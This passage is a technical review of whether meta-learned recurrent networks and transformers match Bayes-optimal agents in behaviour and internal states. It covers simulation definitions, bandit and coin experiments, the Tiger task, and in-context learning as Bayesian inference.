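Comparing four machines shows how matching behaviour, matching states and matching calculations differ. All four make the Bayesian predictions for a coin with a uniform prior over its bias. The first two are the recorder and the counter. The third is a lookup table with a numbered row for every history of up to 20 tosses. Each row contains a prediction and the numbers of the rows to go to after heads and after tails, so the machine never does any arithmetic.

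The fourth machine keeps a running average. It stores its current prediction p, which is also the posterior mean of the bias, and the number of tosses n. It starts with p = 1/2 and n = 0. After heads it adds (1−p)/(n+3) to p, and after tails it subtracts p/(n+3) from p. It then adds 1 to n. On the sequence heads, tails, heads, its prediction goes from 1/2 to 2/3, back to 1/2, and then to 3/5.

| Machine | State after heads, tails, heads | States within 20 tosses | Source of the next prediction | Equivalent to the counter? |
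|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder | the list of three tosses | 2,097,151 | counts the heads in the list | no |
| Lookup table | a row number | 2,097,151 | reads it from the row | no |
| Counter | (3,2) | 231 | divides α by α+β | yes |
| Running average | (0.6, 3) | 231 | has it stored already | yes |

The counter simulates all four machines, as the proof requires. Of the four, only the running average simulates the counter in return. Its state (p, n) converts to the counts α = p(n+2) and β = (1−p)(n+2), and the counts convert back to p = α/(α+β) and n = α+β−2.

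The two equivalent machines reach their predictions in different ways. The counter accumulates evidence and divides when it needs a prediction. The running average corrects its last prediction by a fraction of the error, and that fraction shrinks with each toss. An engineer would probably call the running average a learning rule with a falling learning rate, and might not think of Bayes. The recorder and the lookup table are also isomorphic, though one counts and the other only follows pointers.

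We could merge the rows of the lookup table that have the same counts. This would leave 231 rows and make the table equivalent to the counter, although it still wouldn't add anything up. Two-way simulation determines which histories share a state, but it doesn't determine the format of the states or the calculations that connect them. *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (Milner, 1971) describes groups of mutually simulating programs as only "approximations to the algorithms" that the programs express. None of the four machines stores a whole distribution over biases, though the state of each determines one, and this bears on whether any of them could hold beliefs.

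### Why acting requires less than predicting

Before the last pull of a bandit, the agent needs to remember only which arm has the higher expected reward. It can therefore behave optimally even if its internal state holds too little information to be mapped to the full belief state.

Suppose an agent has four pulls on two arms with uniform priors. It uses its first three pulls on the first arm, and the first two are rewarded. If the third pull is also rewarded, the first arm's posterior is Beta(4,1) and its chance of reward is 0.8. If the third pull fails, the posterior is Beta(3,2) and the chance is 0.6. The second arm is untried, so its chance is still 0.5.

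Mikulik and colleagues define the value of a pull as its expected reward plus 0.95 times the value of the best pull after it, with a value of zero once the episode is over. Before the last pull, only the expected reward is left:

value of arm a = α_a/(α_a + β_a).

The first arm is the right choice in both cases, since 0.8 and 0.6 are both greater than 0.5. An optimal agent can use one memory state for both histories. If it does, no function maps its memory to the full belief state, because the function would have to map that one memory state to two different posteriors.

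The Myhill–Nerode proof still works here, with histories grouped by the actions that follow them. It gives a minimal controller, which can have far fewer states than a belief-tracking machine. Before the last of 20 pulls, the successes and failures on the two arms can form 1,540 combinations, but the controller needs only two states at that point, one for each arm. If a network and a belief-tracking machine choose the same action after every history, both map onto this controller, but this doesn't give a map from the network to the belief-tracking machine.

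A strict simulation can fail even between two Bayes-optimal agents. An agent's reward doesn't depend on its states after histories that its own choices rule out, so an agent that always starts with the first arm can have any memory for histories that start with the second arm. Also, two optimal agents that break an opening tie differently give different outputs from the start, so neither simulates the other, although both earn the optimal reward.

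Training can lead a network to keep more information than it needs to choose its actions. The method that Mikulik and colleagues use for bandits also trains an estimate of future reward. If that estimate comes from the same memory, the network has to distinguish 0.8 from 0.6 before the last pull in the example. It still wouldn't need the whole posterior, because the expected reward of the better arm is enough to make the estimate.

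### When the match is only approximate

Real networks don't satisfy the exact definition. A recurrent network's memory is a list of 64 real numbers, and the lists after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads will almost never match exactly. An exact map from the counter to the network is therefore very unlikely to exist, even if the two lists are very close.

Girard and Pappas relax the relational definition by allowing the outputs of paired states to differ by up to some amount δ, as long as they stay within δ after every step. Setting δ to zero gives the exact definition. If A matches B to within 0.01, and B matches C to within 0.01, we can be sure only that A matches C to within 0.02. Approximate equivalence therefore doesn't sort machines into classes as exact equivalence does. Girard and Pappas also show that, for deterministic systems, the distance defined by approximate bisimulation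 equals the distance between the systems' outputs, so the approximate relation, like the exact one, adds nothing to a comparison of behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues again use a function, and they measure how well it works:

1. They sample sequences of inputs, run both machines on them and record the states.
2. They train a small neural network to serve as φ, predicting the state of M from the state of N.
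3. They calculate the state dissimilarity, the mean squared error between φ(s) and the state that M reaches on the same history.
4. They calculate the output dissimilarity, which compares N's outputs with the outputs that M gives from the mapped states.

Both measures are necessary, because a map can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a recorder might store the number of tosses and the list of results as a binary fraction, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Two twenty-toss histories that differ only in the last toss are then about a millionth apart in memory. The correct predictions after them differ by 1/22, or about 0.045, so a tiny error in the state can cause a substantial error in the output.

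Near-perfect behaviour, unlike perfect behaviour, doesn't guarantee an accurate map from the network's states to the Bayesian's. For example, the states (10,10) and (11,11) both give a prediction of 1/2, and after another head the predictions are 0.524 and 0.522. A network that merged these two states would predict almost as well, but we couldn't recover the exact counts from it.

The size of a state error also depends on the scale of the states. If we multiplied every number in a network's memory by 10 and adjusted the weights to compensate, the network would behave as before, but the squared errors of a map into its states would be 100 times larger. Mikulik and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the states to a common spread before comparing them.

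Their test also checks each step separately. It compares φ(s) with the state that M reached by itself, rather than running M onward from φ(s). If the error is zero after every history, the choice makes no difference, because the steps must then match. If the error is only small on average, a mistake in φ(s) could persist or grow if M continued from it. Suppose φ gives (3,1) after two tosses when the correct state is (2,2). A counter that continued from (3,1) would never correct the mistake, though its effect on the prediction would shrink from 0.25 to 0.045 over the next 18 tosses.

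In one respect, the approximate test is stricter than the exact definition, because φ has to be learnable. Mikulik and colleagues train it on 500 episodes and test it on another 500. For 20 coin tosses, the training episodes contain at most 10,000 of the roughly two million possible histories. From that sample, φ could plausibly learn to count the heads in a recorder's list. It could not learn to do the same for a lookup table with randomly numbered rows, even though the table is isomorphic to the recorder, because the row numbers in the sample would give no information about the others.

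A low error on new episodes is therefore evidence that the network's states are arranged in an orderly way, which matching behaviour alone doesn't guarantee. But a low error doesn't show whether the network had already computed the counts or φ computed them from a record of the tosses. Researchers can help distinguish these possibilities by running the same test on an untrained network, whose memory may record its inputs but hasn't been trained to count them.

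Finally, the result covers only the kinds of history in the sample. With a uniform prior, 500 episodes of 20 tosses include about 24 with each possible number of heads, in many different orders, which is enough to test whether the network treats those orders alike. With a Beta(1,5) prior, 500 episodes would probably not include a run of nineteen heads, so the network's behaviour and memory would be untested on such histories. Mikulik and colleagues consider this the main difficulty in extending their method to more complex agents, since the sampled histories have to cover a large enough share of the agent's possible experiences.

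## Do trained recurrent agents match Bayes-optimal agents in behaviour and in internal states?

Mikulik and colleagues picked 14 tasks for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal agent, and trained ten networks on each from different random starting weights. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents, and in nearly every task the Bayesian state could be computed accurately from the network's memory. Mapping the Bayesian state back to a working state of the network often failed.

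### The tasks and the networks

Ten of the tasks are prediction tasks. Three use coins, with the bias drawn from Beta(1,1), Beta(0.5,0.5) or Beta(1,5), and three use a three-sided die. Two use numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and two from an exponential distribution with an unknown rate. The other four tasks are two-armed bandits, two with rewards of 0 or 1 and two with normally distributed rewards. Every episode lasts 20 steps.

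For each task, a few numbers are enough for the Bayesian. With the die, they are a count for each face. With the normal distribution, they are the posterior mean m and the precision p, which is 1 divided by the variance. An observation x with known precision τ changes them as follows:

m ← (pm + τx)/(p + τ) and p ← p + τ.

If m = 0, p = 1 and τ = 1, an observation of 2 gives m = 1 and p = 2. A further observation of 4 gives m = 2 and p = 3.

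The networks had far more memory than this, so they had plenty of room to keep information that the Bayes-optimal agent discards. Each had an input layer, an LSTM layer with 32 units in the prediction tasks and 256 in the bandits, and an output layer. Each LSTM unit stores two numbers, so the memory held 64 or 512 numbers. Mikulik and colleagues note that three units would be enough in principle for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks trained more slowly and less reliably.

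### How close the behaviour is

For the prediction tasks, the behavioural measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Bayes-optimal agent's prediction and the network's, summed over the 20 steps and averaged over 500 episodes. This equals the network's expected extra loss per episode relative to the Bayes-optimal agent. For the coin with a uniform prior, the median network scored 3.178 before training and 0.006 after.

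We can judge the size of 0.006 by calculating the same measure for some simple predictors:

| Predictor, for a coin with a uniform prior | Extra loss over 20 tosses |
|---|---|
| Always gives heads a probability of 1/2 | 2.7 |
| Bayesian that sees only the last three tosses | 0.76 |
| Bayesian that wrongly assumes a Beta(0.5,0.5) prior | 0.10 |
| Median trained network | 0.006 |

A score of 0.006 means that each prediction was typically off by about one percentage point. The network therefore did better than a predictor that updates correctly from a slightly wrong prior. Across the ten prediction tasks, the median scores after training ranged from 0.001 to 0.066.

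In the bandits, where several choices can be equally good, Mikulik and colleagues measure the difference in reward between the network and the Bayesian player. Their formula sums this difference over an episode, but the published figures are consistent in size with an average per pull. In the bandit with uniform priors, choosing at random earns an average of 0.5 per pull, and always choosing the better arm would earn 0.667. Training reduced the network's gap to the Bayesian player in this bandit from 0.109 to 0.005. In the other three bandits, the final gap was between 0.002 and 0.010.

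Equal reward is weaker evidence of equivalence than equal predictions. If two arms have nearly the same value, a network can choose the worse one and lose almost no reward.

### How the networks get there

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks at regular intervals during training. They measured how differently each pair of networks behaved and how far each was from the Bayes-optimal agent. They plotted the results with multidimensional scaling, which places similar agents close together on a flat map. The ten runs took somewhat different paths early on but all ended close to the Bayes-optimal agent. The networks improved faster at some steps of an episode than at others, learning different parts of the task at different times.

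When run for 30 steps instead of 20, the trained networks continued to behave like the Bayes-optimal agent, although training had never taken them past step 20. This result rules out some of the possibilities from the previous section. A lookup table with rows for 20 tosses has no row for the 21st. A network that, after 13 heads and 6 tails, reused its state for a single head would make all 20 predictions correctly but go wrong soon afterwards. In response to reviewers, the authors extended the runs to as many as 1,000 steps and reported that the networks generalised surprisingly well, but said they couldn't explain why.

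NeurIPS published Mikulik and colleagues' paper along with its reviews. One reviewer asked "why we might expect these systems not to be Bayes-optimal" on such simple problems, and wanted the authors to state and test alternative hypotheses. Another argued that the networks should be expected to succeed, because they could represent the optimal policy and training rewarded it. This reviewer was more surprised by the amount of training, 100 million steps for a two-armed bandit. The authors replied that the networks had converged after between a tenth and a thousandth of the training, but agreed that the method was still inefficient.

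These objections are fair, because the proof from average loss already predicts this behaviour for a network that trains successfully. The experiment adds evidence that ordinary training does succeed on these tasks, and it measures how far the trained networks fall short of optimal. It provides less evidence about harder problems. The same reviewer pointed out that in chess and Go the best move is not a simple function of the position, which is why programs look ahead. In the meta-review of Mikulik and colleagues' paper, a senior reviewer summed up the case for acceptance but doubted that tasks with exact solutions resemble "problems of real significance".

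Mikulik and colleagues toned down some of their claims. In the conference proceedings abstract, they still call meta-learning "a general technique" for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, while in another version of the paper they write that it "might serve as" one.

They also added the networks that see only the last few observations, but compared only their performance. They didn't run the structural test on these networks, although a reviewer had suggested this, partly because of doubts about the test.

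Some later work relies only on the behavioural result. *Meta-learned models of cognition* bases a research programme in psychology on the finding that meta-learning can construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms. Researchers can use this finding to model what people do without assuming anything about how the network's memory is organised.

### From the network's state to the Bayesian's

Before fitting the map φ from one agent's states to the other's, Mikulik and colleagues simplify the recurrent network's state with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They keep as many directions as the Bayesian state has numbers, which for a coin is two out of 64. These directions contained 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' states, depending on the task.

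Each direction is also rescaled to the same spread, so a map that always output the average state would have a state dissimilarity of about 1, and a perfect map would have 0. The map φ has three hidden layers, with 64 units per layer for the prediction tasks and 256 per layer for the bandits.

The table gives the median results for seven of the tasks, before and after training. "State" and "output" stand for the state and output dissimilarities.

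| Task | Network to Bayesian: state | Network to Bayesian: output | Bayesian to network: state | Bayesian to network: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, Beta(1,1) | 0.343 → 0.031 | 0.162 → 0.0006 | 0.209 → 0.015 | 0.152 → 0.030 |
| Coin, Beta(1,5) | 0.445 → 0.023 | 0.419 → 0.0002 | 0.326 → 0.010 | 0.289 → 0.156 |
| Die, uniform prior | 0.091 → 0.014 | 0.194 → 0.001 | 0.085 → 0.005 | 0.176 → 0.010 |
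| Normal, observation precision 5 | 0.214 → 0.011 | 4.567 → 0.013 | 0.015 → 0.006 | 1.277 → 0.746 |
| Bandit, both arms Beta(1,1) | 0.036 → 0.023 | 0.114 → 0.002 | 0.061 → 0.021 | 0.045 → 0.104 |
| Bandit, arms Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2) | 0.028 → 0.040 | 0.150 → 0.004 | 0.051 → 0.095 | 0.005 → 0.008 |
| Bandit, both arms Normal(0,1) | 0.061 → 0.038 | 0.419 → 0.011 | 0.052 → 0.018 | 0.438 → 0.430 |

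For the prediction tasks, the behavioural scores are sums over 20 steps, but the output scores seem to be averages per step. An untrained network gives much the same output whatever its state, so both scores should reflect the same poor predictions. The untrained behavioural scores are about 20 times as large as the untrained output scores, as expected if only the behavioural scores are summed.

The maps from the trained networks' states to the Bayesian states work well. For the coin with a uniform prior, the map φ recovers the Bayesian state with an error of 0.031, accounting for about 97% of the variation. The Bayesian agent's outputs from the recovered states are also almost the same as the network's. The worst result was on one of the exponential tasks, with a state dissimilarity of 0.193 and an output dissimilarity of 0.842.

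Matching behaviour already guarantees that a map exists in this direction. The new finding is that φ can be learned from 500 episodes using only two to four numbers per state, so the recurrent network represents the Bayesian quantities along its main directions of variation. The low output dissimilarity adds little, because once φ recovers the right Bayesian state, comparing outputs repeats the comparison of behaviour.

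### Why untrained networks also score well

Training only reduced the state dissimilarity from 0.036 to 0.023 in the bandit with two uniform arms, and increased it in the bandit with unequal arms. So φ could recover the counts of successes and failures about as well from a network with random weights as from a trained one.

Mikulik and colleagues suggest that this is a "reservoir effect". The name comes from reservoir computing, where engineers keep a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only a separate readout. Each input changes the network's state in a way that depends on the state it was already in, so different histories usually lead to different states. An untrained network can therefore act like the recorder in the previous section, with the counts computed by φ.

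This supports a reviewer's complaint about Mikulik and colleagues' paper that an expressive map, φ, might itself be responsible for the structural findings. Mikulik and colleagues replied that the reduction to a few principal components limits the information φ receives. For the coin, φ gets only two numbers. The reply holds up in the coin tasks, where training cut the state dissimilarity by a factor of 11 or more, because the same kind of map did much worse on an untrained network. In the bandits, training made little difference, so a low state dissimilarity there is poor evidence that training organised the memory.

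In the bandit tasks, the trained network chose the arms, and the Bayes-optimal agent received the network's actions and rewards so that both agents had the same history. When a reviewer asked whether this affected the results, the authors answered that using histories chosen by the Bayes-optimal agent changed the numbers slightly but not the conclusions.

### Why the reverse map fails

The Bayesian-to-network direction matters more, because matching behaviour doesn't guarantee that the Bayesian agent's states can be mapped to the network's. In this direction, the state dissimilarities are low but the output dissimilarities often aren't. For the coin with a uniform prior, the network's own predictions differ from the Bayesian agent's by about 0.0003 per toss on the divergence measure. Replacing the network's state with one calculated from the Bayesian agent's counts raised the difference to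 0.030, about a hundred times as much.

With the Beta(1,5) prior, the difference was 0.156, more than half of what an untrained network scored. In the bandit with Normal(0,1) arms, the replacement lowered the trained network's reward per pull by 0.430, about the same as the 0.415 by which an untrained network fell short of the Bayesian player.

Mikulik and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the networks' sufficient statistics aren't minimal. If a network has different states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, no function can map the Bayes-optimal agent's single state for those sequences to both of the network's states.

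The diagnosis is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain why the outputs are wrong. Suppose the network has separate states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, and predicts 3/5 from both. We could put it in either state and still get 3/5. The outputs might be wrong because φ minimises squared error, and so maps to the average of the two states. The network may never reach that average state by itself, and its output from there could be wrong.

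The method of implanting a state offers another explanation. For a coin, it works like this:

1. φ converts the Bayesian's two counts into positions along the network's two main directions.
2. The authors set the positions along the other 62 directions to their average values over 500 episodes.
3. They convert the result back into 64 memory values and calculate the network's output from them.

Step 2 discards everything the network stores along those 62 directions. They account for only about 6% of the variation in the coin task with a uniform prior, but a direction with little variation can still strongly affect the output. The network's states might also lie on a curved surface. Setting the other directions to their averages would then move the state off that surface and onto a flat plane, where the network's output might be meaningless. This could happen even in a network that reached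 the same state for every ordering of the same tosses. In that network, the positions along the 62 directions would depend only on the counts, so a map that predicted them too could give the right output.

The output error depends on how much the output relies on the discarded variation, as well as on how much variation is discarded. With the Beta(1,5) prior, the two main directions leave out only 4% of the variation, less than with the uniform prior, but the output error is five times as large. The authors didn't measure this reliance separately. The low state dissimilarity doesn't help explain the errors, because it covers only the directions that φ predicts and wouldn't be affected by any traces of order in the other 62.

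Researchers could test more directly for traces of the order of flips by comparing the distance between the network's states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads with the distance between states that have different counts. They could also train φ to predict all 64 numbers in the network's state, so that any failure to recover the full state would count as state error.

A reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues' paper found this failed direction particularly interesting and thought the paper had played it down. The reviewer suggested that the extra distinctions in the network's memory might come from accidental patterns in the training data. These distinctions would be harmless on the training tasks but could change the network's behaviour on others. Mikulik and colleagues replied that their claims cover only the tasks the networks were trained on. They did test one kind of change, longer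 episodes, but the coins still came from the same distribution and the order of the tosses still didn't matter, so a network could keep traces of the order without any effect on its predictions. Testing the reviewer's idea would require changing the task so that those traces mattered.

### Agents that also learn to predict

An agent trained only on rewards does not need to keep the full belief state, as the example of the bandit before its last pull showed. An agent that must also predict its observations needs to keep more of it. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) used a modified version of the simulation test to examine whether adding this prediction task brings the agent's internal states closer to those of the Bayesian agent.

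They used six classes of task:

- a two-armed bandit with fixed reward probabilities and episodes of 40 pulls;
- a changing bandit, where each arm switches at random between two reward probabilities;
- the Tiger task, where the agent opens one of two doors and has to avoid the tiger;
- a version of the Tiger task where the tiger sometimes changes sides;
- an "oracle" bandit, where one arm reveals which other arm is best;
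- a cart that has to find a hidden goal at one end of a track.

The Tiger task is a standard test of information gathering. One door hides a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger, which gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side with a probability of, say, 0.8. Its belief state is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on a given side. After one sound, its belief that the tiger is on the side it heard is 0.8, so opening the other door has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If it listens again and hears the tiger on the same side, the belief rises to 16/17, or about 0.94, and the expected reward for opening the other door rises to about 3.5.

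The standard agent was RL², the recurrent network trained on reward alone. Its recurrent layer had 256 units, followed by a bottleneck, a narrow layer of 4 to 16 numbers through which all information had to pass to reach the actions. The predictive agent had layers of the same sizes, but different training:

1. The bottleneck gives the means and variances of a probability distribution over some hidden variables.
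2. Two further networks use a sample from that distribution, together with the agent's action, to predict the next observation and reward.
3. The prediction errors train the recurrent layer and the bottleneck. A small penalty discourages large changes in the distribution from one step to the next.
4. A separate policy network chooses actions from the bottleneck. Rewards train this policy network but don't affect the layers before it.

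So the predictive agent learns what to remember entirely from prediction, and uses rewards only to learn what to do with it.

### What prediction changes

Both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return in the cart task, both kinds of two-armed bandit, and most of the Tiger tasks. Their internal states differed more than their returns did. The table gives the state dissimilarity for maps from the Bayesian state to each layer, averaged over at least five training runs. The sounds in the Tiger tasks were correct either 80% or 70% of the time.

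| Task | Standard agent, bottleneck | Predictive agent, bottleneck | Standard agent, recurrent layer | Predictive agent, recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.114 | 0.214 |
| Changing bandit, identical arms | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.103 | 0.049 |
| Tiger, 80% | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.250 | 0.283 |
| Moving tiger, 70% | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.354 | 0.207 |
| Oracle bandit | 0.513 | 0.023 | 0.537 | 0.393 |
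| Cart | 0.305 | 0.132 | 0.360 | 0.328 |

In each of these tasks, the predictive agent's bottleneck was closer to the Bayesian state than the standard agent's. The recurrent layers of both agents were much further away, and in the ordinary two-armed bandit the predictive agent's recurrent layer was further away than the standard agent's. Prediction therefore produced one layer, late in the calculation, where most of the extra information was gone, but it didn't remove that information from the network as a whole.

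The recurrent layers also help explain the earlier failures. Kuo and colleagues describe φ as predicting all of a layer's numbers, without principal components or average values. With the moving tiger and 80% accuracy, mapping the Bayesian state to the standard agent's recurrent layer gave a large state dissimilarity, 0.295, but an output dissimilarity of only 0.033, in a task where one mistake carries a penalty of 100. This is what we would expect if the network kept extra information about its history that made little difference to its actions. The result supports the diagnosis of non-minimal memory and suggests that the large output errors in the earlier experiments came partly from how states were implanted. But the tasks and networks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

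Kuo and colleagues don't mention rescaling the layers before comparing the two bottlenecks, so the predictive agent's bottleneck might have a lower squared error simply because its numbers have a smaller spread.

Maps in the other direction, from the bottleneck to the Bayesian state, avoid this problem because both agents have the same target. The predictive agent still had the lower error in three of the six classes, with 0.018 against the standard agent's 0.054 in the two-armed bandit, 0.001 against 0.065 in the oracle bandit, and 0.002 against 0.024 in the cart task. In the changing bandits and most of the Tiger tasks, both errors were below 0.01 and the standard agent's was usually slightly lower, so both bottlenecks contained the belief almost exactly. In those tasks, the predictive agent's advantage depends on the scale-dependent measure, which reflects how much else the bottleneck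 contains.

The two-armed bandit results also fit the idea that acting requires less information than predicting. The Bayesian state could be recovered from the standard agent's recurrent layer with an error of 0.012, but from its bottleneck with an error of 0.054. Some information about the counts was therefore lost between the recurrent layer and the bottleneck, with little effect on the agent's reward.

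Kuo and colleagues tested which part of the design was responsible for the improvement, and it seems to be mainly prediction. A narrow layer wasn't enough, because the standard agent had one of the same size. Training the earlier layers on rewards as well as predictions brought no consistent improvement. The effect of removing the penalty on changes in the distribution depended on the task. In the oracle bandit, the error in recovering the Bayesian state from the bottleneck rose from 0.001 to 0.244. But in the changing bandit with identical arms, the map from the Bayesian state to the bottleneck improved slightly, and in the cart task its error fell from 0.132 to 0.032. These last two changes could again reflect a difference in scale.

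### When the standard agent's behaviour fails too

The oracle bandit has 11 arms and lasts six pulls. One of the first ten arms pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The last arm, the oracle, pays a tenth of the best arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the best. An agent that pulls the oracle first and then the best arm five times earns 25.55 on average, while one that ignores the oracle and tries the other arms one at a time until it finds the best earns an average of 14.4.

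The predictive agent learned the optimal policy. The standard agent learned to pull the oracle arm first, but didn't consistently use the answer, a number such as 0.3, to choose an arm. It therefore failed at using information rather than at exploring, unlike the RL² agents that stuck to Norman and Clune's safe arm. Its bottleneck was also far from the Bayesian state on every measure. We can't tell from this whether the poor representation caused the poor choices or both came from stalled training.

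Kuo and colleagues also tested whether a better match in internal states helps an agent on a new task. They trained both agents on the moving tiger with sounds that were right 70% of the time, then tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agent averaged a return of −15.94, close to the optimum, and the standard agent averaged −25.56. For the oracle bandit, they trained both agents with the best arm always among the first five, then moved it to arms 6 to 10, and the predictive agent adapted faster.

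Neither result isolates the effect of the internal states. The standard agent was already weaker before testing, since it had failed to reach the optimal return in training on both the oracle bandit and the moving tiger with 70% accuracy, the only Tiger task where it failed. The Tiger returns also don't clearly show good inference. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Kuo and colleagues use, an agent that listened at every step and never opened a door would get about −15.7 in an episode of 30 steps, and −17.4 in one of 40. The predictive agent got −15.94, about the same as this policy would, so the gap between the agents may largely reflect how often the standard agent opened the wrong door. A cleaner test would compare two agents that had both reached the optimal return in training and differed only in their internal states.

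## How closely do transformers match Bayesian predictions in context?

In the experiments with recurrent networks, the researchers chose the task distribution and therefore knew the right prior. Large language models learn from ordinary text with no explicit tasks, yet they still adapt to examples in a prompt. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the early language model GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model which adapts like this is using Bayes' rule to infer what the examples have in common.

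### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues assume that every training document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, that governs which words tend to follow which. They represent each concept as a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a word from each. The best prediction of the next word is then the posterior predictive distribution, with the concept as the hidden task. Examples in a prompt that all share a concept should shift the posterior towards it. If a typical example is half as likely under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples cut the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of about 1,000.

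However, prompts differ from ordinary documents. A biography might go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but it rarely goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt can when one example ends and the next begins. Xie and colleagues prove that the posterior still converges on the right concept if each example provides enough information to outweigh the misleading effect of these unnatural transitions. The predictor's most likely answer then becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows.

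The proof assumes that the language model reproduces the distribution of its training documents exactly, and that the prompt's concept is among those in training. So the theorem is about the exact Bayesian predictor for a mixture of hidden Markov models. It shows that this predictor can learn from prompts unlike its training documents, but not that a transformer is such a predictor.

Xie and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with more and longer examples in the prompt, but not when all the training documents came from one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. A low loss on documents also didn't guarantee good answers to prompts. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer with a loss of 1.33 got 81% of the answers right, while an LSTM with a slightly worse loss of 1.35 got 96% right. Prompts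 of this kind are rare among documents, so they have little effect on the average loss, like the run of nineteen heads in the earlier coin example.

Rearranging the same four examples changed the transformer's accuracy by 10% to 40%. Even the exact Bayesian predictor could respond to the order of the examples, because each part of a document from a hidden Markov model depends on the part before it. The change in accuracy therefore isn't clear evidence for or against Bayesian prediction.

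### Training a transformer on a chosen prior

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, trained transformers specifically to output posterior predictions. They call the result a prior-data fitted network, and its training is meta-learning on artificial datasets:

1. A program draws a task, such as an unknown function, from a prior that the user has chosen.
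2. It generates a dataset of inputs and outputs from that task and hides some of the outputs.
3. The transformer receives the rest of the dataset and predicts each hidden output, with the same log loss as in the coin task.
4. The program adjusts the weights and draws a new task.

The proof that this works applies the earlier coin argument to whole datasets, and again it doesn't show that training finds the best weights. Müller and colleagues also point out that the network approximates the predictions "without ever instantiating the posterior" over tasks, since training doesn't require that step.

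They tested the method on Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions with an exact formula for the posterior predictive. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones in the cases they plotted, and its loss was close to optimal for datasets of up to 2,000 examples. They then made the functions' smoothness and scale unknown, which leaves no formula for the exact prediction. The network achieved a lower loss than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster than either. Because the loss equals the distance from the exact prediction plus a constant, the lower loss means that the network was closer to that prediction than the approximations were.

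These transformers have no positional encodings, the signals that normally mark each item's position in the input, so the order of the examples can't affect the prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) lists prediction from tables of data, causal inference and the search for good experimental settings among the current uses of such networks.

Wakayama and Suzuki split a network's expected error into its distance from the Bayesian prediction and the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor faces. For the coin after heads, tails, heads, the posterior is Beta(3,2), which has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04. If a network predicts 0.62 instead of 0.6, its expected squared distance from the true bias is 0.04 + 0.02² = 0.0404. Better training can remove only the 0.0004, and reducing the 0.04 takes more tosses.

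They also consider tasks from several families, such as straight-line and curved functions. If each example favours the true family on average, the expected error from not knowing the family shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. They trained a transformer based on GPT-2 on two families for which the exact Bayesian prediction has a formula. The gap between the transformer's predictions and the exact ones generally fell as the training sequences became longer or more numerous. A curve based on both the length and number of sequences accounted for 91% of the variation in this gap, while curves based on only one accounted for 3% or less. After enough training, the transformer's error closely followed that of the exact Bayesian predictor. With a few examples, it approached the error of a Bayesian predictor given the family in advance.

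The bound applies only to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, although their paper's title calls in-context learning "provably" Bayesian. The evidence for a standard transformer is experimental.

### Few training tasks or many

In the coin experiments, each training episode used a newly drawn coin. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) instead trained transformers only on a fixed set of M randomly drawn tasks. Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. An example consists of a list x of eight random numbers and an output y = w·x plus noise, and the transformer sees up to 16 examples of a task.

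Two Bayesian predictors are relevant here. One uses the M training tasks as its prior, giving each an equal chance. It estimates w as a weighted average of the M lists, with the weight of each list w_i proportional to

exp(−Σ(y − w_i·x)² / 2σ²),

where the sum runs over the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other predictor uses the whole normal distribution from which the M tasks came. Its estimate is the same as that of ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while pulling the weights towards zero. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call them the memorising and the generalising predictor.

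The memorising and generalising predictors can give very different predictions. Suppose training used only two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.9, drawn from a uniform distribution. A new coin then gives ten heads in 20 tosses. The memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the two training coins, assigns the 0.2 coin 315 times the probability of the 0.9 coin and predicts heads with a probability of 0.202. The generalising predictor, whose prior is the uniform distribution, gives 0.5.

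The proof from average loss shows that the memorising predictor is optimal for the training data. Raventós and colleagues' transformers matched this predictor when trained on up to about 64 tasks, and performed badly on new tasks. Those trained on more tasks matched it less closely, and with 32,768 training tasks they did as well as ridge regression on new tasks.

Training on more sequences per task moved the transformer towards the memorising predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, more sequences moved it closer to ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss.

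Raventós and colleagues tested some simple explanations. Four times as much training left the threshold unchanged in a smaller transformer, which makes it less likely that the networks just needed more time. The transformer also did not behave like a memoriser with an imprecise memory. It did better on new tasks than a memoriser in which each stored task was replaced with a small cloud of similar tasks, even when the researchers chose the best width for the clouds. However, the threshold fell when they penalised large weights, and in small networks it rose when they added capacity.

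### Why generalisation can be temporary

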